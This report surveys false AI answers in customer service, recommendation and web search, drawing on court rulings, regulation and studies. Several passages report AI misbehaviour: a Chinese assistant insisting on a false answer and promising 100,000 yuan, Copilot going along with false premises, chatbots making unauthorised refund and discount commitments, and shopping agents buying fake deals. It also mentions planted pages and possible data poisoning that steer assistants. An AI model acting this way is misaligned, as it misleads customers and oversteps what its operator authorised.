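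An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document counts as one of the 960 errors but not as one of the 224 hallucinations. It still misinforms the customer, so the share of customers who received bad information could be higher than 22%.

Cho and colleagues also ran a laboratory test in which they controlled the documents. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each answered 404 questions from the Korean dialogues, and every answerable question came with a passage that contained the answer. Of the 808 responses, 35, or 4%, were contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant. In the field test, the same three types made up 148 of the 224 confirmed cases. By the same extrapolation, that is about 14% of all answers. Supplying the right passage may explain part of the difference, but the questions were also different, and a language model graded the laboratory answers while people graded the field answers.

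In the laboratory, GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times and Gemini 3 times, while Gemini answered without evidence 44 times and GPT-4o 14 times. If a company switched from one model to the other, its customers would see different kinds of mistakes, and the company would need to change what it checks for.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The most famous case of a chatbot misstating company policy probably did not involve a language model. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the return flight. Air Canada refused because it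 did not allow retroactive applications. An employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records three defences. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. It also relied on terms in its tariff, which sets out its contract with passengers.

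The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected all three defences. He took the first to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. On the link, he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The tariff defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

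The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it was negligent in making the statement, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost something as a result. Rivers found all five elements and awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

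Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. An airline spokesperson later said that it was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available", according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Moffatt received the advice 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is consistent with that account. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, in which case the mistake could have come from a wrong or outdated script.

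The case is therefore poor evidence that language models invent policies. Many accounts overlook this. PYMNTS files the case under "AI chatbot hallucinations", and Goldman's article on Cursor quotes a security executive who treats it as an earlier example of the same problem. The case is more useful on liability, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

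Even if Air Canada had checked its chatbot's answers, they would still have been the airline's statements. But checks bear on whether a company was negligent. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and he mentioned no evidence of testing or monitoring. A company that could show both would have a better argument, though it might still lose. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer interviewed by National Magazine, raised two questions that the tribunal did not have to answer: whether following established standards would defeat a negligence claim, and whether a customer who knows that AI is unreliable can reasonably rely on it.

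The chatbot's reply linked to a page that contradicted it, so a simple filter that compared the two could have caught the error and might have prevented the dispute.

### The Hangzhou ruling

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim over a false AI answer, partly because the developer had taken precautions. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, a man had asked a general-purpose assistant about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the assistant insisted that it was right. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

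The court first decided that the promise did not bind the developer. Under Chinese law, an AI system cannot form a legal intention of its own, and the court found no evidence that the developer had used the assistant to make such an offer. It also held that the user could not reasonably treat the assistant's words as the developer's commitment.

The court then had to choose between strict product liability, which can make a producer liable for a defect even if it was careful, and fault-based liability, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant did something wrong. It treated generative AI as a service rather than a product and applied the fault-based rule. It reasoned that AI output has no stable quality standard to inspect against, and that strict liability would burden developers and hold back innovation.

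In assessing fault, the court expected stricter review of illegal content than of merely inaccurate content. Chinese rules require developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to ensure that every answer is right. The court found it sufficient that the developer had displayed notices that answers might be wrong, completed the required security filings and shown evidence of several layers of safeguards. It also stressed that the user had suffered no actual harm.

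According to the lawyer Ivy Liang in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, AI providers in China have so far successfully defended claims over false answers when they could show robust controls, clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards, such as retrieval.

A company with a support chatbot should be cautious about relying on the ruling. The court reasoned that a general assistant gets a huge number of unpredictable questions on every subject, and that checking all of its answers for accuracy was not technically feasible. A shoe shop, however, knows that customers will ask about refunds, and it has the correct answer on file. Customers also have more reason to trust a shop about its own refund period than to trust an assistant that offers them 100,000 yuan.

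In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made the fault-based approach the default nationwide. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's opinions do not create new law but guide judges in applying existing law. When judges assess fault, they should consider what the defendant did to prevent harm and how far it could foresee and control the risk. Filtering a chatbot's answers therefore helps a company's case, but foreseeability may count against a company that runs a support chatbot, since it can easily foresee a question about refunds.

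### German courts and the British regulator

European decisions in 2026 have given less weight to companies' precautions. A cosmetic clinic in Germany used an AI chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the chatbot, when asked about the two managing directors, described them as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither doctor held. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such claims.

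The clinic had argued that the chatbot was a third party, but the Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with Moffatt and sees early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hamm judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

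The customer in Moffatt wanted money for a past loss, while the association in Hamm wanted to stop the false statements. German courts can grant such an injunction without proof of fault, so evidence of careful testing would not normally defeat one. Checks still help the clinic, because another false answer could breach the order. Under the judgment, which the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the managing directors can be detained for up to two years in total for repeated breaches.

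Sixteen days later another German court, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, took a similar line on a general tool, holding a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements in its AI-generated summaries. It treated the summaries as the operator's own content rather than as search results, so the operator could not use the legal protection that search engines and hosting services have for other people's content. Among other things, the court barred the operator from claiming that one company engaged in fraud. The outcome differed from Hangzhou partly because the Munich claimants were companies whose reputations the summaries had damaged, while the Hangzhou claimant was a user who had lost nothing.

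In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, its guidance for businesses on AI systems that answer customers' queries, process refunds and recommend products. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for what such a system does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the system. The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*.

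The guidance also tells businesses to train and test their systems to respect refund rights and give accurate product information, and it recommends human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *UK's CMA sets AI consumer law guidance*. These steps can reduce the number of breaches, but the business remains responsible for any that occur.

### When the chatbot makes a promise

A false statement about a policy can also be a promise, as in "We will refund you." The customer may want the company to keep the promise, not just compensate for the mistake. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound by its agent's promise if it led customers to believe the agent could make it, even if it never gave the agent that power. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official support role could have such authority.

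Under this approach, a company's reasonable checks on its chatbot would be a weak defence, because the test is what the customer could reasonably believe. Hinojosa also argues that standard disclaimers should not let a company escape liability. Hinojosa answers the objection that companies would adopt chatbots more slowly by arguing that companies choose and control these systems, while customers cannot tell which promises the company has authorised. The doctrine has limits, since a customer who accepted an ordinary refund offer would have a stronger case than one who spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount.

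Chinese consumers complain that businesses break promises made by their chatbots. According to Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), the China Consumers Association found that chatbots had made explicit commitments on fees, discounts and after-sales terms. After customers bought on that basis, the businesses refused to honour the commitments, saying that AI answers did not represent the company's position.

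A national standard that took effect in China on 1 September 2026 limits what a chatbot may settle alone. People's Daily's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026) reports that a chatbot may answer ordinary questions if the company labels the replies as AI-generated and warns of the risks. On prices, discounts, refunds, compensation and contract changes, it may explain the rules and collect documents, but an employee or a standardised process should give the final confirmation. At the shoe shop, the chatbot could still explain the 14-day rule, possibly wrongly, but it could not approve a refund by itself.

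The standard is a recommendation, so ignoring it brings no automatic penalty. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer, told People's Daily that regulators and courts may still refer to it in disputes. A company whose chatbot approves refunds without such confirmation could then find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

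## Why do language models recommend items that do not exist?

A conventional recommender scores every item in a catalogue for a particular customer and shows the items with the highest scores. Its suggestions may be poor, but they are always real items. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast this with a language model, whose output is not limited to a catalogue. The model predicts a title word by word, so the result can sound right without naming anything that exists.

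*A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (2023) gives the example of "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)", a plausible title for a film that does not exist. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) found that a recommender using a small, older model suggested a restaurant called "BistroChili's". On average, 4% of the films it recommended, 7% of the books and 13% of the local businesses did not match any item in the data.

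The out-of-catalogue rate also counts real items that the seller does not stock. The customer can't buy those either.

### Four models and three catalogues

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four general-purpose models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. The study used three public catalogues: 62,423 films from MovieLens, 150,346 local businesses from Yelp and 890,874 toys and games from Amazon. For each of about 300 people per catalogue, the model received the person's 30 most recent choices and had to recommend ten more items. The table shows the share of these recommendations that were not in the catalogue.

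| | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

The models recommended items from memory, without access to the catalogues, like a support chatbot with no support articles. These rates therefore do not apply to a shop that gives the model its stock list or restricts what it can write.

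The catalogue made much more difference than the model. Ravikumar hypothesises that models have memorised film titles, which appear all over the web, while most toy titles rarely appear outside shopping sites. The audit did not test this directly, but the hypothesis fits the argument that models guess most about facts they have seldom seen. Another result from the audit also fits that argument. Ravikumar set aside one item that each person had chosen and grouped people by how popular that item was. Among Amazon customers, 52% of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue for those with popular items, compared with 28% for those with obscure items. For Claude, the share fell from 50% to 40%.

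Newer models may have memorised more titles, but memory alone cannot tell a model what a shop has in stock today.

### When do two titles name the same toy?

To calculate these rates, Ravikumar had to decide whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. This was difficult because models often write a real item's name slightly differently from the catalogue. A program that accepted only exact matches (after standardising the characters) recognised half of the items that a human reader could find there.

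Researchers therefore use looser rules, but these also make mistakes. The most common rule compares the sets of words in two titles and gives a perfect score if one set contains the other. If a catalogue entry is cut short to "Wooden Train" and a model invents "Wooden Train Station with Working Lights", the rule would count the invention as a real toy. A stricter rule that accounts for title length avoids this error but misses real items with alternative names. It failed to match "Se7en" with the MovieLens entry "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

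Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand, 78 of them toys, and compared the methods with those labels. The published figures imply these rates for the toys:

| Method | Toys counted as out of catalogue |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 53% |
| Exact match | 95% |
| Stricter rule | 90% |
| Common word-set rule | 24% |
| LLM judge | 54% |

In this comparison, each method was given only eight possible matches per title. Researchers usually run the word-set rule over the whole catalogue, which gives it many more chances to find a false match. When Ravikumar did this, the rule classified only about 6% of the toys as outside the catalogue, compared with 51% under the human labels, weighted to represent all the recommendations. A published out-of-catalogue rate can therefore be very unreliable unless the researchers have checked their matching method.

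F1, the standard score for such methods, would not have revealed the problem. It combines how many real items a method recognises with how often its matches are right. A program that accepted every title would have scored 0.78, better than the stricter rule's 0.76. Ravikumar instead chose the method whose overall rate came closest to the human one. This was an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which picked whichever of the eight possible matches named the same item, if any did.

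The judge was wrong about 22% of the individual toys, but its errors in the two directions almost cancelled out. It can therefore be used to estimate a rate, but it is much less well suited to filtering outputs, because a filter has to be right about each item. Allowing for the judge's errors and the small number of labels, Ravikumar puts the rate between 42% and 61% for toys, 8% and 17% for businesses, and 0.6% and 7% for films. One person provided all the labels, but that can't explain such a large gap between films and toys.

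### Why confidence does not help

Ravikumar also asked the models to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. The average rating for every combination of model and catalogue fell between 67 and 86, although the share of recommendations in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. If the ratings had reflected whether an item existed, they would have been high for films and low for toys.

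Each model's confidence stayed at roughly the same level whatever it was recommending, averaging 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and 24 to 43 points overconfident about toys.

Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed. A waterproof boot with a wide fit may be an excellent suggestion for a particular hiker even if nobody makes it. To test this on the Yelp businesses, Ravikumar tried a prompt that tied the question to the catalogue. Llama's average confidence rose from 75 to 86, and its out-of-catalogue rate fell from 12.9% to 1.5%. Claude's confidence fell from 67 to 53, although its recommendations also became more accurate. The new prompt also changed which businesses the models recommended, so the fall in Llama's rate does not show that its confidence had become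 a better guide to whether an item existed.

Filtering out the recommendations with the lowest ratings did little to reduce the share of items that were not in the catalogue. Ravikumar tested this with the original ratings, using data from separate customers to set cut-offs that should keep 95%, 90%, 85% or 80% of the items that were in the catalogue. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and cut-off, withholding everything below the cut-off reduced the out-of-catalogue rate by at most 1.65 percentage points. The median reduction was 0.02 points, and in 18 combinations the rate rose slightly.

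Suppose a model recommends 100 toys, of which only 50 exist, and rates the real toys no higher than the invented ones. Withholding the 20 lowest-rated toys will remove about 10 real toys and 10 invented ones. About half of the 80 toys the customer sees will still be invented.

### Item numbers and short histories

Other tests report much lower rates, partly because their task is easier. *SRBench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, most of them older than Ravikumar's, on films, beauty products and Yelp businesses. The models recommended items by number instead of by title. The prompt described the items in the customer's history and gave the range of valid numbers, for example 1 to 1,682 for films. Any number in the data counted as a real item, so a model could score well even if it couldn't match its numbers to items.

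Most of the rates were below 1%. On Yelp, only 0.02% of Llama-2's numbers were invalid. But its five suggestions included the customer's actual next choice only about 1% of the time, which shows how little a valid number says about quality. (The task is hard, and conventional recommenders managed only 0.3% to 3%.)

Li and colleagues also compared full histories with short ones, which contained only the customer's last five items. A new customer has a short history, so a shop would want to know whether this leads to more invented items. These are some of the largest changes:

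| | Full history | Last five items |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-3-turbo, beauty products | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.2, beauty products | 0.03% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking), Yelp | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Yelp | 17.5% | 0.06% |

The rate rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 8, and many of the changes were tiny. The last row is also doubtful, because the paper's discussion associates the 17.5% with short histories but its results list that figure under full histories. Short histories may make invalid numbers more likely for some models, but these results are weak evidence for a general rule.

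Numbers are easy to check. Li and colleagues looked up each one and removed it if it was not in the data. A shop can do the same with its own product numbers, which avoids having to match titles.

### Four ways to keep a model to the catalogue

The simplest remedy is to put a list of items in the prompt and tell the model to choose from it. A shoe shop could search its stock for waterproof boots and give the model the first 50 results. The model still writes its answer freely, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can name something outside the list. A large shop also can't fit everything it sells into the prompt. Amazon's 890,874 toy titles would run to millions of words, so the model can choose well only if the search has already found suitable items.

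Another approach lets the model write any title and then replaces it with the nearest real one. *Distillation Matters* (2024) describes how BIGRec, the system from the paper with the Iron Man example, does this. Software converts the model's title into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures the distance to every real item and recommends the closest. The result is always in the catalogue, but it may be far from what the customer wanted. If the shop has no waterproof boots, the system might replace an invented waterproof boot with a real one that leaks. Any description the model wrote for the invented boot would then be false of the real one.

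A company can also replace titles with short codes. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues gave every item a sequence of four codes, each from a set of 256. The first code roughly represents the item's description, and each later one corrects what the earlier codes missed. The model learns to write these sequences, and software looks up the matching item. But four codes allow about 4.3 billion combinations, and a catalogue of a million items uses fewer than one in 4,000 of them, so the model can still write a sequence that matches no item. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026), around 99% of one trained model's outputs corresponded to real items, and the rest were invalid.

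To remove the remaining nonexistent items, developers restrict decoding, the process that turns the model's probabilities into text. Software stores all the valid titles or codes in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two of them differ. At each step, the model can generate only a continuation that appears in the tree.

### A worked example of restricted decoding

Imagine a shop that sells three boots: the Alpine Winter Boot, the Alpine Trail Boot and the City Chelsea Boot. A customer asks for something warm. At each step, the software discards the words that do not lead to a real title and scales up the others so that they add up to 100%:

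**new probability = original probability ÷ total original probability of the allowed words**

| | Free choice | Restricted choice |
|---|---|---|
| First word | Alpine 60%, City 20%, Nordic 20% | Alpine 75%, City 25% |
| After "Alpine" | Summit 50%, Winter 30%, Trail 10%, others 10% | Winter 75%, Trail 25% |
| After "City" | Snow 99%, Chelsea 1% | Chelsea 100% |

The last word is always "Boot". Without the restriction, the model would most often produce "Alpine Summit", which the shop doesn't sell. With it, the model produces "Alpine Winter Boot" with a probability of 75% × 75%, or about 56%, and cannot invent a title.

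The same example shows a weakness of the restriction. The free model would have written "City Chelsea" only 0.2% of the time (20% × 1%), because it was likely to continue "City" into the name of a snow boot. Under the restriction, the probability rises to 25%, since "Chelsea" is the only word that can follow "City". The City Chelsea Boot now ranks above the Alpine Trail Boot (19%), even though the free model was 30 times as likely to write "Alpine Trail". *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that the accuracy of this method depends heavily on the first few pieces of a title, and describes an alternative, TransRec, that can start from any position in the title.

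Liao and colleagues try to reduce such problems by applying the same restriction during training, so that the model learns to choose among the allowed words. They also use a second model to rewrite long product titles as short, distinctive ones. Special markers in the text show where a recommendation starts and ends, and the restriction applies only between them, so the model can write the rest of its reply normally.

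They compared three versions of their system, all based on the same small Llama model, on catalogues of video games, films and toys. One version restricted the model to titles in the catalogue, and another restricted it to item codes. In the third, the model wrote no title. When it reached the start of a recommendation, software used its internal state to look up the nearest real item. None of the three recommended an item outside the catalogue. Their design guarantees this, so accuracy is the more informative comparison. The two restricted versions did best overall at predicting what each customer chose next.

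Restricting a model can slow it down. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that keeping the prefix tree on a separate processor, a common arrangement, doubled the time the model took. The paper proposes turning the tree into a table of numbers that AI chips can process quickly.

A prefix tree also does not record whether the shop can supply an item to a particular customer. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes this problem in a search engine being built for Uber Eats, the food delivery service. Each restaurant on the page must deliver to the customer's address, and each dish must belong to the restaurant above it. These conditions change with every search. Fang and colleagues number the items so that each branch of the tree holds consecutive numbers, which lets the software quickly check whether a branch contains anything the customer can order. Every page they generated passed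 a separate check against the catalogue, although one straightforward version of the method made each step take about five times as long.

*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) notes that restricted decoding blocks invalid titles but does not guarantee that an item is relevant to the customer. The model can still mention an invented product in the unrestricted part of its reply. If the catalogue itself contains a false listing, restricted decoding will allow it, just as an assistant that searches the web may recommend a fake shop.

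### A real item for a false reason

Even when the boot exists, the model may give a false reason for buying it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) distinguishes between reasons that describe a feature the item lacks, such as a waterproof lining, and reasons that appeal to a preference the customer doesn't have. For example, the model may recommend the boots "because you love hiking" to someone who once bought a walking pole as a gift. Checking a product database can expose the first kind of error but not the second, because the database doesn't record customers' preferences.

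Models readily invent facts about customers. When Park and colleagues had GPT-4o infer people's profiles from the films they had watched, it got the occupation wrong for 93% of people, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. It described many of them as film critics, though nobody in the data had that occupation. A recommender that relied on such a profile could suggest a real film based on false facts about the customer.

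The usual measures of quality may miss these errors. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) found a large gap between how well explanations read and how accurate they were, because common tests give more weight to similarity in meaning to a reference text than to factual support. Wang and colleagues add that an inaccurate explanation can still be persuasive.

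A real item can also fail to meet a condition the customer stated. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* with 149 Reddit requests for car advice that specified a transmission type or which wheels the engine should drive. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers compared the recommended cars with official fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed 34 conflicts, half of them from Mistral-14B, and found 356 recommendations that met the condition.

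The researchers could neither confirm nor contradict the other 2,739 answers (88%), mostly because the language model had not identified the exact version of the car or the records did not settle the question. The 34 conflicts are therefore a minimum. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no conflicts, but the researchers could confirm only 80 and 44 of their answers, respectively, out of 447 each. A similar check was much easier for headphones, where the researchers confirmed the connection type in 795 of 924 answers and found no conflicts.

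Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RecRM-Bench*, offer a larger collection of errors, from Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. They examined 9,391 responses from its recommendation system:

| Type of error | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items, or false details of real ones | 3,066 | 33% |
| False general claims or advice | 1,188 | 13% |
| None | 6,165 | 66% |

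The shares add up to more than 100% because 1,028 responses contained both types of error. The first row combines invented shops and products with false details such as a wrong price or address, so it does not show how common each was. But this system had search results to work from and still made errors about items, so access to a catalogue does not guarantee that a model will describe the items correctly.

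Zeng and colleagues built the collection to train a model that recognises errors, so they needed many good and bad examples. The 33% is therefore not an estimate of how often Meituan's customers receive false information. They describe the responses as real but do not explain how they selected them. People labelled the first 2,000 responses, and a language model then labelled the full set using instructions based on that labelling.

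The model the researchers trained on this collection agreed with the labels 71% of the time, while general-purpose models agreed between 41% and 67% of the time. A checker that approved everything would have been right about 66% of the time if the test responses had the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the whole collection. Of the errors the researchers analysed, 73% were false alarms, in which the checker objected to a response labelled correct.

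## How does false information on the web reach an assistant's answers?

A general assistant that searches the web, unlike a support chatbot or a recommender, uses pages that anybody could have written. If a page contains a false claim, the assistant can repeat it without inventing anything.

### From a search to an answer

A web-searching assistant typically works in four steps. The model turns the customer's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software fetches some of the pages and extracts the passages that best match the question. The model then condenses those passages into an answer, often with links.

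Neither the search engine nor the model necessarily tests whether a page is true. Search engines rank pages largely by how well they match the query and by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites, and people who want a high ranking can manufacture both. The model can compare the pages with each other and with what it learned in training, but on an obscure subject there may be only one page and nothing in the training text to contradict it.

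Condensing search results into one answer also removes clues about their reliability. Someone who reads the results may notice that a web address looks odd, or that only one blog makes a particular claim. In the assistant's answer, that claim appears in the same fluent prose as everything else. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, points out that scammers can manipulate traditional search engines too, but that chatbots present their answers as definitive and reveal little about how they reached them.

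Outsiders can't easily tell which pages an assistant uses. Publishers can block the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) of some AI companies. Columbia Journalism Review reported a test of eight AI search tools on news in which some tools retrieved information from publishers that had blocked them, though the researchers had expected the tools to decline questions about those publishers. The choice of pages can also change from one search to the next. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which about half of the brands an assistant suggested changed when the researchers asked the same question twice.

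### Planted pages

A BBC journalist wrote a blog post that falsely described him as a champion hot-dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users, according to Futurism. The claim was easy to plant because nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating. Small businesses and new products are vulnerable in the same way.

Fractl, a marketing agency, ran an experiment with a made-up company, and AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs. That figure is the highest result, not the average, and Fractl benefits if businesses worry about how they appear in AI answers. Still, the result shows that an assistant can recommend a business that does not exist.

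Assistants differ in how they handle such fictions. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, published by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, describes a test with an invented brand called Xarumei. The experimenter asked each assistant 56 questions, some based on false premises such as a defective product that never existed. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly, drawing on the brand's website and pointing out what did not exist. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Copilot handled neutral questions but went along with leading ones, a form of sycophancy also found in support chatbots.

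Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat Xarumei as real because it did not appear in their search results or training data. This kept them from describing an imaginary product, but it would work less well once pages about the brand appeared in their results.

### Imitation shops

Besides planted pages that make false claims, the web contains sites built to look like somebody else's. In June 2026 TechSpot's *PSA* reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to clones of two British retailers' sites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones copied the look of the real shops and offered discounts of up to 80%. They accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

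Russell & Bromley was especially easy to imitate. It went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so it no longer had its own website. Customers kept searching for its bags and could find clone sites with addresses such as "russellandbromleylondon". Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that somebody may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by getting misleading pages into its data. However, the scam does not require poisoning. If a search returns a clone, an assistant can copy its product names and prices accurately and still send the customer to a fraudulent site.

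The largest count of such links comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026 and published the results in November (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions covered where to buy a brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were.

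Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Podqi counted shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a scammer could buy it later. Podqi also counted every mention of a risky site, even when the assistant warned against it. The published shares make it possible to separate these cases:

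| What the assistant did with the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | 5% |
| Mentioned it without comment | 34% | 3% |
| Advised against it | 9% | 1% |

About one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, Perplexity and Gemini together gave a warning in only about 3% of such answers. Gemini's advantage therefore came from showing fewer risky sites, not from warning customers about them.

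Answers to questions about international delivery and regional shops included risky sites 16% of the time. Sometimes the assistant made up a regional shop for a brand that had none, which is an ordinary hallucination and wasn't caused by a web page. In another case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones, probably because small brands have fewer genuine pages to outrank the false ones.

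Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and it chose the questions. If it asked about regional shops more often than real customers do, the overall figure will overstate the rate in everyday use. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, so the results may be out of date. They do not show how many people clicked on a link or lost money.

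Some AI systems now place orders themselves, so the customer has no chance to notice a strange address. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did.

### Old pages and misread pages

Many false answers come from pages written in good faith. Some are out of date, and an old page can still rank highly because other sites have had years to link to it.

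In an independent test of leading chatbots, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Its staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive subjects.

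Several models also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An assistant could make this mistake even with an accurate page. If a page explains a rule for Scotland and the assistant omits "in Scotland", the answer becomes false for most people who might ask.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, likewise found that AI search tools often misread information. Its experts assessed six tools' answers to 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. One question contained a wrong figure for the ISA allowance, the amount that British savers can put into tax-free accounts each year, and the error went uncorrected. A search would have turned up the right figure, but an assistant that accepts the customer's number is unlikely to check it.

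Sometimes the page lacks the detail the user asked for. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes research suggesting that chatbots answer confidently even when pricing information is missing. A model that finds the right laptop but no price lacks the fact it needs, as does a support chatbot whose articles do not mention refunds.

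### Are assistants wrong about shopping 86% of the time?

*Study* (Cawley, September 2026) reported that the four leading AI models got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. The figure came from Product.ai, a start-up that checks product claims against evidence, but it did not measure how often the models answered incorrectly.

The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test by Product.ai, which wrote 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. Product.ai put each question five times to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, for 40 answers per question and, after a few gaps, 8,794 in all. For 86% of the questions, the answers contained a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction on a detail that was easy to check.

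The 86% is therefore a share of questions, not answers. Suppose someone asks how much a pair of boots weighs, and seven of the eight versions always give the right weight while the eighth always gives the wrong one. The question has a repeatable conflict, even though 35 of the 40 answers are right. If each version had a 22% chance of being wrong about a question, independently of the others, at least one of the eight would be wrong on 86% of the questions.

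Checking for conflicts can also miss errors. If all eight versions rely on the same outdated page, they will agree and all be wrong.

Longer answers give more opportunities for a conflict. Questions asking to compare two products produced a conflict 97% of the time, compared with 75% for simple factual questions. A comparison may contain a dozen specifications, and a disagreement about the number of ports on a laptop counts as a conflict even if the recommendation is the same.

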